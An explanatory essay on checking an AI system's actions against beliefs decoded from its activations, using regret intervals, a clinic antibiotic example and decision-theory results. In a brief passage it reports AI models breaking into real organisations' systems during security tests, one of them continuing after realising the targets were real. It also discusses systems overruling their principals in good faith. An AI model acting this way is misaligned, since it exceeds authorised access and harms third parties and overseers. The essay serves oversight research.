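# Judging an AI system's action when only some of its beliefs can be read

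## What does it mean to check an action against a model's decoded beliefs?

Checking an action against decoded beliefs is a way of judging an AI system that acts on behalf of a principal, the person or body whose interests it should serve. The verifier, whoever judges the action, estimates the system's beliefs from its internal states and works out which action would have been best for the principal given those beliefs. The system passes if no other available action had higher expected utility for the principal under the system's own beliefs, so an honest mistake about the facts does not count as a failure.

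Researchers can already run such tests on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and software agents, but only in small artificial settings and for some of the beliefs that might matter. A belief that the verifier cannot read may justify an action that looks wrong, and the system may expect an action that looks right to do harm.

### Why go by the system's beliefs and not by results?

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, points out that a system with the right aims may cause harm by accident while a misaligned one happens to cause none, so a harmful outcome cannot by itself establish misalignment. Großmann compares judging by outcomes to hindsight, which negligence law tries to exclude by judging an act on what was knowable at the time. The belief-relative criterion is more lenient than negligence law because it judges an action by what the system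 believed, not by what it should have found out. A system that jumps to a foolish conclusion and then acts sensibly on it therefore passes. Assessing how the system formed its beliefs requires a separate test.

The distinction has already mattered in practice. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests, mostly because the test instructions had led them to believe that everything they met was a simulation. One model carried on after recognising that its targets were real, and another stopped.

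Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed separating what an AI system is trying to do from what it knows. Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, calls an AI system aligned with an operator H if it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". He later called this property intent alignment in an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021). His example is an assistant who buys apples for H because he thinks H likes them, when H in fact prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, as is one who overlooks a harmful side effect because he doesn't know enough. The distinction is appealing partly because wrong aims and missing knowledge need different fixes. Better information improves an assistant who means well, but it may only help an assistant with other aims achieve them.

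Christiano admits that the definition is extremely imprecise, partly because it is unclear how words like "intention" and "motive" apply to an AI system. The belief-relative criterion is one way to sharpen it. It replaces "trying" with choosing the action that is best for the principal according to the system's own beliefs. The replacement is not exact, because Christiano's assistant may be wrong about what H wants, whereas the criterion takes the principal's utility function as known and allows only for errors about the rest of the world. His assistant may also mean well but reason badly, like a doctor who miscalculates a dose. Such an assistant fails the criterion despite having good motives, so failing it does not prove bad intent, even when all of the system's beliefs are known.

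A system that maximises its principal's utility according to its own beliefs may also do things the principal would not approve of. Abram Demski illustrates this in *Policy Alignment* (2018) with a few imagined cases in which the AI knows the human's utility function perfectly. In the simplest case, the AI and the human start from very different assumptions. A plan looks good to the AI but bad to the human, and there is no time to find out who is right. The AI would carry out the plan if it maximised human utility by its own beliefs, but would hold back if it did what the human would want.

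In the counterfactual mugging, the decision to pay can depend on what the agent knows. A very reliable predictor stakes money on a digit of pi. If the digit comes out one way, the predictor asks for a payment. Otherwise, it gives a larger prize, but only to someone who would have paid in the first case. A human who does not know the digit may want a helper that pays when asked, because that policy is profitable on average. An AI with a million digits of pi in memory refuses because it knows that the payment is a pure loss.

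One reader objected to Demski that a helper who knows the winning lottery numbers ought to buy the ticket, even if its owner, who doesn't know them, would rather it didn't. Demski replied that an owner who trusts the AI's beliefs about lotteries will approve of the policy of buying, and an owner with good reason to distrust them has no reason to want the purchase. That seems right about what people would want from a helper, but it adds a second standard, which is whether the owner would approve of the policy. The belief-relative criterion only identifies systems that work against the principal, so a system that overrules the principal in good faith passes it.

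Passing the check is also not a reason to hand decisions over to the agent. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that would always pass, because it has the principal's payoffs and picks whichever option has the highest expected payoff by its own beliefs. Using a theorem by Dorst and colleagues, they show that the principal should be willing to leave every possible decision to this agent if and only if she "totally trusts" it. An agent with perfect aims but poor beliefs falls well short of total trust, which requires that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she comes to expect at least that much too.

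### Reading a belief with a probe

In decision theory, a belief is a probability, a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the believer thinks something is. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, here for the principal. The expected utility of an action is the average of its utilities across the possible states of the world, weighted by the probability of each state. A bet that adds 10 units of utility on heads and subtracts 2 on tails has an expected utility of 4 for someone who thinks heads and tails are equally likely.

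Researchers have to infer a language model's beliefs from its activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes for each word or piece of a word and recomputes at each layer. To do this, they train a probe, a second and much smaller model, to predict a fact or a probability from those activations. The probe's output is a decoded belief.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid of walls and open cells to a goal square, one step at a time. They recorded the model's activations at the end of the prompt, just before it began to reason. They then trained a small network, called a probe, to predict from those activations and a square's coordinates whether the square held a wall, open floor, the goal or the agent. Running the probe on every square produces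 a map of the grid as the model seems to represent it. The map was right about roughly 70% of squares.

They then scored each of the model's moves twice, once against the real grid and once against the decoded map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were best moves on the map, ranging from 37.4% in the most maze-like grids to 88.4% in fairly open ones. At face value, more than half of the model's errors came from false beliefs about the grid. Some of that share may be chance, since there are only four possible moves and an inaccurate map will sometimes make a wrong one look best.

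A map that keeps only the most likely label for each square discards the model's uncertainty, but calculating expected utility requires the full probabilities. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the full probabilities for the same model in a grid with a key and a locked door. They train one probe for the agent's position, one for whether it holds the key and one for whether the door is open. They then multiply the three sets of probabilities and rescale the products so that the 142 possible situations add up to 1. They warn that a successful probe shows only that someone can extract the information from the activations, and doesn't give direct access to what the model believes.

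### The check as a formula

Once the verifier has a decoded belief *b*, the principal's utility function *u* and a list of the available actions, the check on a chosen action *a* is a subtraction:

**R(a) = max E_b[u(a′)] − E_b[u(a)]**

E_b is the expected value under the belief *b*, and the maximum is over every available action a′. R is zero if no available action had higher expected utility under *b* than the one the system took. Otherwise, R is how much more expected utility the best action had.

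Okcu and colleagues call the result of this subtraction the belief–action gap. They infer the values from the model's own choices, so their gap measures whether the model acts consistently with itself. If we use the principal's utilities instead, the subtraction measures whether the model acts for the principal.

The formula averages over the possible states before comparing actions, so R measures only how far the system fell short of the best it could do with what it believed. Comparing the action with the best one in each state and then averaging the losses would also penalize the system for not knowing which state it was in. Okcu and colleagues show that this larger average loss is exactly R plus the value of perfect information, the gain from learning the true state before acting.

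R is often above zero even when nobody suspects bad aims. In about 95% of the repeated games in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), the language model would have earned more by playing the best response to its decoded belief.

### The clinic

Suppose an AI system in a clinic is deciding whether to give a patient an antibiotic, and only some of its beliefs can be read. Withholding the drug is worth 0 to the principal. Treating is worth +10 if the patient is infected and not allergic to the drug, −2 if the patient is neither infected nor allergic, and −40 if the patient is allergic, infected or not.

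The system withholds treatment. The verifier has a probe for infection, which returns a probability of 0.9. It has no probe for allergy, so it uses the base rate, 2% of patients, and assumes that infection and allergy are independent.

| Patient | Probability on the verifier's figures | Worth of treating | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, not allergic | 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882 | +10 | +8.82 |
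| Neither infected nor allergic | 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098 | −2 | −0.20 |
| Allergic | 0.02 | −40 | −0.80 |

The contributions add up to about 7.8 and withholding is worth 0, so the system seems to have lost about 7.8 by withholding. This loss is the action's apparent regret. It is called apparent because the verifier supplied one of the two beliefs used to calculate it.

Suppose the system had found a line in the patient's notes about a bad reaction years ago, and put the chance of allergy at 30%. A patient without the allergy gains 8.8 from treatment on average (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 2). Treating is then worth 0.7 × 8.8 − 0.3 × 40, or about −5.8, so withholding was right by a wide margin. Let q be the system's credence, or degree of belief, that the patient is allergic. Treating and withholding are equally good when 8.8 × (1 − q) = 40 × q, which gives a break-even credence of 8.8/48.8, or about 18%.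 Withholding is right above that credence, and treating is right below it.

An unread belief can also hide a real fault. If the system had treated the patient while assigning a 30% probability to an allergy, its action's apparent regret would have been zero, even though by its own beliefs it would have been doing the principal 5.8 worth of harm.

The choice to withhold does not reveal the missing belief either. A system that agreed with the verifier on the 2%, but valued an allergic reaction below about −431 where the principal values it at −40, would also withhold. Demski points out that one can trade probabilities off against utilities without changing any decision, so behaviour alone cannot show which of them is responsible. The first system read the notes carefully, while the second has priorities that the principal does not share. A third might hold the verifier's beliefs and the principal's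 values and withhold by mistake.

The verifier calculates the same apparent regret, 7.8, for each of the three. Whether withholding was right by the system's own beliefs depends on whether its credence in allergy was above 18%, and the verifier cannot see that credence.

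## When does an unread belief change the verdict?

In the clinic, the verifier could read the 0.9 probability that the system gave to infection, but not its belief about an allergy, which could overturn the verdict. The verifier also couldn't see most of the evidence the system had used, such as the patient's notes and laboratory results. Unlike an unread belief, unread evidence often doesn't change the verdict, because the system has already used it to form the beliefs that the verifier can read.

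### Evidence the system has already used

Suppose the system withholds the antibiotic, and someone defends it by pointing to a negative laboratory test that the verifier never saw. If the system saw the result before the probe took its reading, the 0.9 probability of infection that the probe read already takes the test into account, so the test gives no further reason to withhold. The test comes back negative for 2.5% of infected patients and 90% of uninfected ones, so a negative result is 36 times as likely without an infection as with one. Assuming the system weighed the test correctly, it must have started at odds of 324 to 1 in favour of infection, and the test brought those odds down to 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9.

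A verifier who applied the test to the 0.9 would be using it twice. The odds would fall again, from 9 to 1 in favour to 4 to 1 against, a probability of 0.2. With the allergy still at 2%, treating would then seem worth −0.4 instead of 7.8, and the verifier would excuse the system because of evidence that had not persuaded it. Adjusting the 0.9 would also be wrong if the system had overlooked the test, because its belief when it acted was still 0.9.

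The philosopher of science Suppes gives a general reason for this in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence* (1966). He starts from a puzzle about a man called Jones, who is between 50 and 60 and also between 55 and 65. Jones's probability of living another fifteen years is lower given the second fact than given the first, so he seems to have two different probabilities of surviving.

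The usual answer appeals to the requirement of total evidence, which Rudolf Carnap stated in 1950. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that the odds at which someone should be willing to bet depend on the probability given all the relevant evidence they have at the time. Suppes thinks we can do without this rule, because the puzzle comes from mixing the probabilities someone holds before learning Jones's age with the ones she holds afterwards. Her later probabilities already reflect what she has learned, so she can reason from them without asking whether she has left any evidence out.

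A decoded belief is like one of those later probabilities if the probe read it after the evidence came in, but it reflects the evidence's effect on that belief alone. Suppose a blood count shows a high number of eosinophils, white cells that often multiply in people with allergies. The result may hardly affect the system's belief about infection but double its credence in an allergy. A verifier with a probe for infection alone would miss the effect that matters. So when someone cites hidden evidence in the system's defence, the verifier should ask which beliefs it affected and whether the probes read all of them.

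### Four gaps in a reading

The simplest gap is a missing proposition, like the allergy in the clinic. It is easy to overlook because the formula requires a number for the allergy, and the result looks just as precise when that number is the verifier's guess.

Suppose the verifier gets a second probe that reads the system's credence in an allergy perfectly. The verifier then knows both probabilities but not the joint distribution, which is how likely the system thinks each combination of infection and allergy is. The combination matters because an allergy lowers the outcome's value by 50 in an infected patient, from a gain of 10 to a loss of 40, but by only 38 in an uninfected patient, from a loss of 2 to a loss of 40.

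Let q again be the credence in an allergy. If the system thinks that an allergy would occur only together with an infection, treating is worth 8.8 − 50q, and the break-even credence is 17.6%. At the other extreme, the system thinks that the patient is certainly allergic if not infected. Treating is then worth 10 − 50q once q is at least 10%, and the break-even credence is 20%. Assuming independence gave 18%. With the allergy probe at 19%, the verdict depends on how the two beliefs fit together:

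| What the system believes | Infected, not allergic | Neither | Allergic | Worth of treating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy occurs only with infection | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.19 | −0.7 |
| Allergy and infection are independent | 0.729 | 0.081 | 0.19 | −0.5 |
| Any patient without an infection is allergic | 0.81 | 0 | 0.19 | +0.5 |

A system that thinks the patient's rash must come from either an infection or an allergy has beliefs like those in the last row, and it would be wrong to withhold. A system with the same two separate probabilities but the beliefs in the first row would be right to withhold.

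The uncertainty grows with the number of propositions. Suppes proves that if each of *n* premises has probability at least 1 − ε, the probability that all of them are true is at least 1 − nε, and that this bound cannot be improved in general. Suppose a plan works only if ten conditions all hold, and ten probes each return 0.95. The system's probability that the plan will work could then be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.95. Multiplying the ten readings gives 0.60, but this assumes the conditions are independent. Okcu and colleagues make nearly the same assumption when they multiply their probabilities for the agent's position, the key and the door.

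A reading can also be out of date. Suppose the result of the same laboratory test arrives after the probe has returned 0.9. A negative result now lowers the system's belief from 0.9 to 0.2, so withholding is right. The decoded 0.9 and the negative test therefore count against the system only if the reading came after the test. The map that Arghal and colleagues decoded from the end of the prompt could not include anything the model worked out later, which is why some experiments read beliefs both before and after a model has reasoned.

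Late evidence matters only if it could have changed the best choice. The statistician I. J. Good proved a theorem in 1967 that helps show when it could. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof, which compares choosing now with choosing after a free observation. Someone who waits can pick the best action for each result instead of one action for all of them, so she expects to do at least as well as if she chose now. She expects to do strictly better unless one action is best whatever the result.

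In the clinic, treating without waiting for the test has an expected utility of 7.82. The system should expect about 11% of such patients to test negative, and treating them would lose an average of 0.41 each. Waiting therefore adds only about 0.05 to the expected utility, although it reverses the verdict for every patient who tests negative. A weaker test that could never bring the probability of infection below about 23% would not reverse any verdict, so the verifier could use a reading taken before that test just as well as one taken after it.

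Finally, the reading may be coarse or wrong. Suppose a probe shows only whether the system thinks a proposition is more likely than not. That is enough for infection, because with the allergy at 2%, treating is worth at least 3.1 whenever the probability of infection is above one half. It is nearly useless for allergy, because "less likely than not" covers everything from 0 to 50%, and the break-even credence falls within that range. A probe for "allergic" may also fail to distinguish a mild rash from a dangerous shock. If the −40 is an average over such cases, a system that puts allergy at 20% but expects only a rash, worth −5, is right to treat, even though the verifier's figures would make treating look slightly harmful.

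How much an error matters depends on the payoffs. If infection and allergy are independent, an error of one percentage point in the infection reading changes the value of treating by about 0.12, and the same error in the allergy reading changes it by about 0.49. The infection reading of 0.9 would have to be about 67 points too high for withholding treatment to be the better choice, while an allergy reading of 10% would only have to be 8 points too low.

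### When the decoded beliefs are enough

For some choices the verifier can ignore everything the probes do not read. Let d(s) be the payoff of one action minus the payoff of another in state s. Let f₁, …, f_k be the quantities whose expected values the verifier has decoded. For a proposition such as "the patient is infected", f is 1 in the states where it is true and 0 in the others, so its expected value is simply its probability. Suppose that in every possible state

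**d(s) = c₀ + c₁f₁(s) + … + c_k f_k(s)**

where the c's are fixed numbers. Then the payoff difference is a constant plus a weighted sum of the decoded quantities. Taking expected values on both sides gives

**E_b[d] = c₀ + c₁E_b[f₁] + … + c_kE_b[f_k]**

The right-hand side contains only fixed numbers and decoded ones, so the system's undecoded beliefs cannot change the result of the comparison.

Suppose the clinic can also move the patient to a single room, which is worth 5 more than leaving them on the ward if they are infected and 3 less if they are not. If the system's decoded probability of infection is 0.9, moving the patient is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 3 = 4.2 more on average. This difference depends only on whether the patient is infected, so no unread belief about the patient's allergies can justify leaving them on the ward.

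The antibiotic example fails the condition, even with separate probes for infection and allergy. Treating a patient with neither has a payoff of −2, so the constant must be −2. Infection alone raises the payoff by 12, and allergy alone lowers it by 38. A weighted sum would therefore give a patient with both a payoff of −2 + 12 − 38 = −28, but the actual payoff is −40. If the drug still cured the infection in an allergic patient and the payoff were −28, the two separate probabilities would be enough.

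The verifier could also get the missing information by choosing different probes. Treating is worth −2, plus 12 times the probability that the patient is infected and not allergic, minus 38 times the probability of an allergy. The verifier can therefore settle the choice by reading those two probabilities, but not by reading the probabilities of infection and allergy separately.

When the condition fails and the system gives every state some probability, the readings don't determine the expected payoff difference. A small shift of probability between states can change that difference without changing any decoded number. In the clinic example, moving 0.01 from "infected only" to "both" and 0.01 from "allergic only" to "neither" lowers the worth of treating by 0.12, while the probabilities of infection and allergy stay the same.

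An unread belief does not always change the verdict. With infection at 90% and allergy at 2%, treating is worth between 7.8 and 8.0, whatever the probability of having both. With allergy at 30%, it is worth between −6.2 and −5.0. The verifier can still reach a verdict from a range if the whole range is on one side of zero.

The condition also applies to only one pair of actions at a time, so clearing an action requires comparing it with every alternative, although one better alternative is enough to show that it was not the best. More seriously, the condition depends on the verifier's list of states and payoffs. If the verifier had never thought of allergies, the payoff difference would appear to be −2, plus 12 if the patient is infected. The condition would seem to hold, and the verifier would conclude from the decoded 0.9 that withholding was wrong. So a verifier can safely ignore unread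 beliefs only if the list includes everything that affects the payoffs.

### Is every partial check worthless?

The debate over behaviourism offers an older reason to doubt checks based on a few beliefs. Gilbert Ryle argued in 1949 that a belief is a disposition to behave in certain ways. A gardener who expects rain leaves his watering can in the shed and keeps his coat handy. As U. T. Place recounts, Peter Geach replied in 1957 that this works only if we take the gardener's wants for granted. A servant who wanted to ruin the garden might behave quite differently. Geach's other example is Dr Johnson, who stood bareheaded in a market-place to do penance. He may have expected rain as firmly as any gardener, but we would not recognise that from his behaviour unless we knew what he wanted.

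Other beliefs matter as well as wants. In *Perceiving*, Chisholm tries to define what it is for a man to expect to meet his aunt at the railway station, without mentioning his other beliefs. The definition might be that he is in a state that meeting her there would satisfy. But if he thinks he is at the bus terminal, he may be surprised to see her, even though he has met her where he expected to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) credits Chisholm and Geach with the general lesson, now often called the holism of the mental, that no mental state leads to any particular behaviour without further mental states.

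The argument from holism is strongest against attempts to work out beliefs from behaviour alone. The verifier instead decodes beliefs from the system's activations and takes the utilities from the principal. The system's own wants would help to explain why it withheld the drug, but the verifier does not need them to decide whether withholding it was best for the principal. Other beliefs can still matter, because a 0.9 probability of infection does not determine the best action by itself. But holism does not imply that every other belief matters to every choice. For the single room, the verifier needs only the probability of infection. For the antibiotic, it also needs the probability of an allergy and the probability that the patient has both.

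Place compares this to Ohm's law. Predicting the current in a wire requires knowing both the voltage and the resistance, but the higher of two voltages will drive more current through the same wire whatever its resistance. Similarly, some comparisons between actions can be made without reading every belief, and the condition on payoffs covers a large class of them.

Carnap's requirement of total evidence suggests a different objection, that the verifier is judging the system on only part of what it knew. Torsell describes an example by the logician Janina Hosiasson, who asked in 1931 how likely a face-down card is to be a jack, queen or king. For someone who knows only that the card came from a full pack, the probability is 3/13. For someone who also notices a mark on the back, and knows that only a fifth of the marked cards are jacks, queens or kings, it is 1/5. The system may likewise have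 noticed evidence that the verifier has not. If the decoded belief came after the system noticed that evidence, the belief already reflects it. If the evidence affected only unread beliefs, it matters only if those beliefs enter the payoff difference. Carnap's requirement covers relevant evidence, and evidence that cannot change the expected payoff difference is not relevant to the choice.

When the condition fails, the objection is sound, and the obvious remedy is to read more of the system's beliefs. Good's theorem, which seems to support reading as much as possible, assumes that observations are free and probabilities are exact. He extended it to evidence a person already has by treating a look at one's own records as another free observation, but probes take time and money. McLaughlin, in *Rationality and Total Evidence*, argues that a rational inquirer should look for the optimal amount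 of evidence instead of all of it. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's result does not carry over to people with imprecise beliefs, given plausible rules for how they should decide. A verifier who knows only a range for the system's beliefs is in a similar position, so the theorem does not guarantee that another reading will help. In the clinic, once the verifier has decoded a 0.9 probability of infection and has a figure for allergy, learning how the two overlap can change the verdict only if that figure is between 17.6% and 20%.

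## What can be said about a single action?

A verifier who has decoded only the clinic system's 0.9 probability of infection knows little about the rest of its beliefs. The system might be sure that the patient has an allergy, or sure that they don't. The credal set is the set of all complete probability distributions that fit what the verifier has decoded. In the clinic, a complete distribution gives a probability to each of four states: infected only, allergic only, both and neither. The credal set contains every distribution in which the probabilities of "infected only" and "both" add up to 0.9.

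Each distribution in the set gives its own value of R, the expected utility that the action lost against the best alternative. Together these values form the action's regret interval, which leads to one of three verdicts:

- The action is wrong under every compatible belief if the lowest value in the interval is above zero.
- The action is right under every compatible belief if the highest value is zero.
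- The verdict is undetermined if the lowest value is zero and the highest is above zero.

The regret from withholding the antibiotic is 0 if the system is sure of an allergy and 8.8 if it is sure there is none. The verdict is undetermined because the regret could be anywhere in that interval. The apparent regret of 7.8 is one point in it.

### Computing the interval

Linear programming is a standard method for finding the highest or lowest value of a weighted sum when the unknowns have to satisfy linear equations and inequalities. Here the unknowns are the system's probabilities b(s) for the states s. Let mᵢ be the decoded value of the quantity fᵢ, such as 0.9 for infection. The lowest possible loss from action *a* is the smallest number *r* for which some distribution *b* satisfies all of these conditions:

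- r ≥ Σ b(s)[u(a′, s) − u(a, s)] for every available action a′
- Σ b(s)fᵢ(s) = mᵢ for every decoded quantity
- b(s) ≥ 0 for every state, and Σ b(s) = 1

If the smallest *r* is above zero, the action is wrong under every compatible belief. If it is zero, the solution includes a distribution under which the action was best, so the verifier can examine that specific belief as a possible justification. To find the highest possible loss, the verifier calculates the largest expected advantage each alternative could have over the action, then takes the maximum.

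According to Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, finding every option that is best under some compatible belief takes one linear program per option. The number of states is a harder limit than the number of options, because ten yes-or-no propositions give 1,024 states and twenty give more than a million.

The method can also account for probe error, because a range for a reading is a pair of linear inequalities. Suppose the verifier trusts the infection probe only to within 5 percentage points, and knows only that the system puts the chance of an allergy at 10% or less. Treating is then worth between 3.2 and 9.4, so withholding is still wrong under every compatible belief. An assumption that two unread propositions are independent is harder to include, because it multiplies two unknowns, which makes the problem nonlinear.

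To compare two actions, the verifier has to subtract their payoffs in each state before looking for the extremes. Suppose the clinic also stocks a branded version of the antibiotic that costs more and is worth 1 less in every state. If only the system's belief about the infection has been decoded, the ordinary version is worth between −40 and 8.8 and the branded one between −41 and 7.8. These ranges overlap almost completely, but the branded version is worse by exactly 1 whatever the system believes.

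### Actions that no belief can excuse

Suppose the system gives the patient an inert pill, which is worth −1 in every state because it costs money and does nothing. Giving no treatment is worth 0, so the pill's regret is at least 1 under any belief. If a probe decodes a 0.9 probability of infection, the regret interval runs from 1 to 9.8. The verifier needs the probe to find the upper end of that interval, but can judge the pill a bad choice without it.

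An action can also be indefensible when no single alternative is better in every state. Suppose a patient has one of two infections, X or Y. The X drug is worth 10 against X and 0 against Y, the Y drug is worth 0 against X and 10 against Y, and a broad drug is worth 4 against either. The broad drug beats the X drug if the infection is Y, and beats the Y drug if it is X. But if the system thinks X is at least as likely as Y, the X drug's expected value is at least 5, and otherwise the Y drug's is more than 5. The broad drug is therefore never the best choice, and its expected value is between 1 and 6 lower than the best drug's.

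Tossing a fair coin between the X drug and the Y drug would give an expected payoff of 5 against either infection, which is more than the broad drug gives in either case. This random mixture therefore dominates the broad drug, even though neither narrow drug does so alone. It proves that one of the two narrow drugs would have been better than the broad drug, whichever infection the system thought more likely. The proof doesn't require recommending that a patient's treatment be chosen by coin toss.

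If the broad drug is worth 6 against either infection, the proof fails. A system that puts the probability of X between 40% and 60% expects no more than 6 from either narrow drug, so choosing the broad one is defensible. If the broad drug is worth exactly 5, it is best only for a system that thinks X and Y equally likely, and then all three drugs tie. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) gives a general result that covers such ties: an action is never the only best choice if and only if some mixture of the other actions does at least as well in every state.

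### The Wald–Pearce lemma

The statistician Abraham Wald (1949) and the economist David Pearce (1984) proved the general rule behind these cases. No belief makes an action best if and only if some alternative, or some mixture of alternatives, beats it in every state. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) starts from their lemma to study a problem where an outside analyst knows a decision-maker's utilities but not her information.

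One direction of the proof assumes that a mixture beats the action in every state. The mixture then has higher expected utility than the action under any belief. The mixture's expected utility is an average of the expected utilities of the actions in it, so at least one of them does at least as well as the mixture. That one is better than the original action, which is therefore not best under any belief.

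For the other direction, de Oliveira and Lamba imagine a game. Nature picks a belief *q*, and the agent picks a mixture α of the available actions. The agent wins the amount by which α beats the original action *a* under that belief:

**g(α, q) = E_q[u(α) − u(a)]**

Suppose *a* is best under no belief. The agent can then win something against every belief that Nature might pick. Because the set of beliefs is closed and bounded, there is also some fixed amount above zero that she can win against all of them, though perhaps with a different mixture each time. The minimax theorem of game theory removes that last qualification. Since g is linear in α and in *q*,

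**min_q max_α g(α, q) = max_α min_q g(α, q)**

The left side is above zero, so the right side is too. This means that a single mixture beats *a* under every belief. Those beliefs include certainty about each state, so the mixture beats *a* in every state, which completes the proof.

The argument still works if Nature may pick only from the credal set, because an average of two compatible beliefs is also compatible. An action is then wrong under every compatible belief exactly when a single mixture of actions has higher expected utility than it under all of them. That mixture can still do worse than the action in some states. For example, with infection decoded at 90% and allergy at 2%, treating has higher expected utility than withholding under every compatible belief, although it is far worse for a patient who turns out to be allergic. So, unlike the case against the inert pill, the case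 against withholding depends on the readings, and it fails if the allergy reading is badly wrong.

### One excuse for all the alternatives

Decision theorists have studied a similar problem, called imprecise probability, in which a person's beliefs are too vague to give each event a single probability. Troffaes compares several rules for choosing in this case. The philosopher Isaac Levi's rule, E-admissibility, keeps an option if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the credal set. A verifier who finds an action wrong under every compatible belief has found that it is not E-admissible.

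The main competing rule, maximality, keeps an option unless some single alternative beats it under every distribution in the set. As *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) explains, the distribution that excuses the option can therefore differ for each alternative, whereas E-admissibility requires one distribution that works against all of them. The broad drug worth 4 passes maximality because it is better than the X drug if the infection is probably Y, and better than the Y drug if the infection is probably X. It fails E-admissibility because no single distribution favors it over both.

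The rules can also disagree when some beliefs have already been ruled out. In an example from Troffaes, a chooser knows only that a coin's probability of heads is between 28% and 70%. One of six options pays 2.35 whichever way the coin lands. Another, the heads bet, pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails, and a third, the tails bet, pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads. The sure payment beats the heads bet only if the probability of heads is below 35%, and beats the tails bet only if it is above about 41%. The sure payment is therefore not E-admissible, because at every probability at least one of these bets has a higher expected payoff. It is still maximal, because no single option has a higher expected payoff across the whole range. Choosing the tails bet with probability 20% and the heads bet with probability 80% would yield an average of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands, which is more than the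 sure payment.

Troffaes says the choice between the rules depends on the decision-maker's goals, though he counts it in favour of E-admissibility that no mixture of options can beat one that passes it. A verifier has a stronger reason to prefer E-admissibility. The credal set here describes what the verifier doesn't know about the system, and if the system acted on a single probability distribution, any excuse for its action must also rest on a single distribution. Maximality would make more sense for a system whose own beliefs were vague. The two rules always agree when there are only two options, such as treating and withholding.

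### Acquittal is as fragile as condemnation

If the system treats the patient, its apparent regret is zero. But it may have been certain that the patient would have an allergic reaction, in which case treating reduced the principal's expected utility by 40. The regret interval is 0 to 40 for treating and 0 to 8.8 for withholding, so treating could be a far more serious fault than withholding, even though it looks like the right action.

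Better readings of the allergy belief would change both verdicts:

| Decoded, besides infection at 90% | Withholding loses | Treating loses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 8.8 | 0 to 40 | Undetermined for both |
| Allergy at most 50% | 0 to 8.8 | 0 to 16.2 | Undetermined for both |
| Allergy 19% | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.7 | Undetermined for both |
| Allergy 2% | 7.8 to 8.0 | 0 | Treating right, withholding wrong |
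| Allergy 30% | 0 | 5.0 to 6.2 | Withholding right, treating wrong |

A verifier who assumes 2% from the base rate gets roughly the numbers in the fourth row, but can justify only those in the first. This is true whether the verifier is clearing a system that treats or condemning one that withholds. In practice, wrongly clearing a system is easier to miss, because an action that looks right gives nobody a reason to investigate.

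A firm acquittal is very hard to reach when none of the system's beliefs have been decoded. The system could have been certain of any state, so the action must be at least as good as every alternative in every state. Decoded beliefs relax this requirement, as the decoded probability of 0.9 did for the move to a single room.

An acquittal also depends on a complete list of alternatives. Suppose the clinic has a second antibiotic that is safe for people with the allergy, worth 9 to an infected patient and −2 to anyone else. If the probability of infection is 0.9, this drug is worth 7.9, whatever the system believes about allergies. Withholding treatment is now worse than the best option by at least 7.9, so the verdict on it changes from undetermined to condemned. The original antibiotic is no longer acquitted, even when the verifier has decoded an allergy probability of 2%, because it is then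 worth between 7.8 and 8.0, which may be slightly less than the safe drug.

Adding an alternative never lowers the loss, so a condemned action stays condemned. But a condemnation can be wrong if it relies on an alternative that the system did not really have. If the safe antibiotic was out of stock, or the system believed it was, the verifier should not use it in the comparison. The verifier therefore also needs to read the system's beliefs about which actions it could take.

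By contrast, a further accurate reading cannot overturn a firm verdict of either kind, though it can make an undetermined verdict firm. It removes distributions from the credal set, so the lowest loss cannot fall and the highest cannot rise.

### What the verifier must know about utilities

All of these verdicts depend on knowing the principal's utility function, but some require knowing less of it than others. The verifier can condemn the inert pill knowing only that the principal would prefer no treatment to it in every state. Condemning the broad drug also requires knowing how large the payoffs are, because the drug fails with a payoff of 4 but not with a payoff of 6.

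Dominance still holds under one kind of mistake about utilities, misjudging how much a whole state matters. Suppose infection X matters twice as much as the verifier thought. The payoffs become (20, 0) for the X drug, (0, 10) for the Y drug and (8, 4) for the broad drug. An even mixture of the narrow drugs now gives (10, 5), which still beats the broad drug in both states. But a verdict that relies on decoded probabilities can change under the same mistake. If the system puts X at 40%, the Y drug has the higher expected payoff under the original payoffs, 6 against 4, but doubling the payoffs for X makes the X drug better, 8 against 6.

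Risk aversion can also make the broad drug the best choice. Suppose that 10, 4 and 0 are days of illness avoided, and that the principal's utility is the square root of the number of days. This function is concave, so each further day adds less utility than the one before. The broad drug then has a utility of 2 against either infection, while tossing a coin between the narrow drugs has an expected utility of only about 1.6. The broad drug becomes the best choice for a system that gives X a probability between about 37% and 63%.

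This is an instance of a general result. *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior* (Weinstein, 2016) shows that in games, the set of strategies rational players might choose always grows as they become more risk-averse. *A Note on Comparative Ambiguity Aversion and Justifiability* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2016) independently proves the corresponding result for a single decision-maker, that greater risk aversion enlarges the set of actions that are best under some belief.

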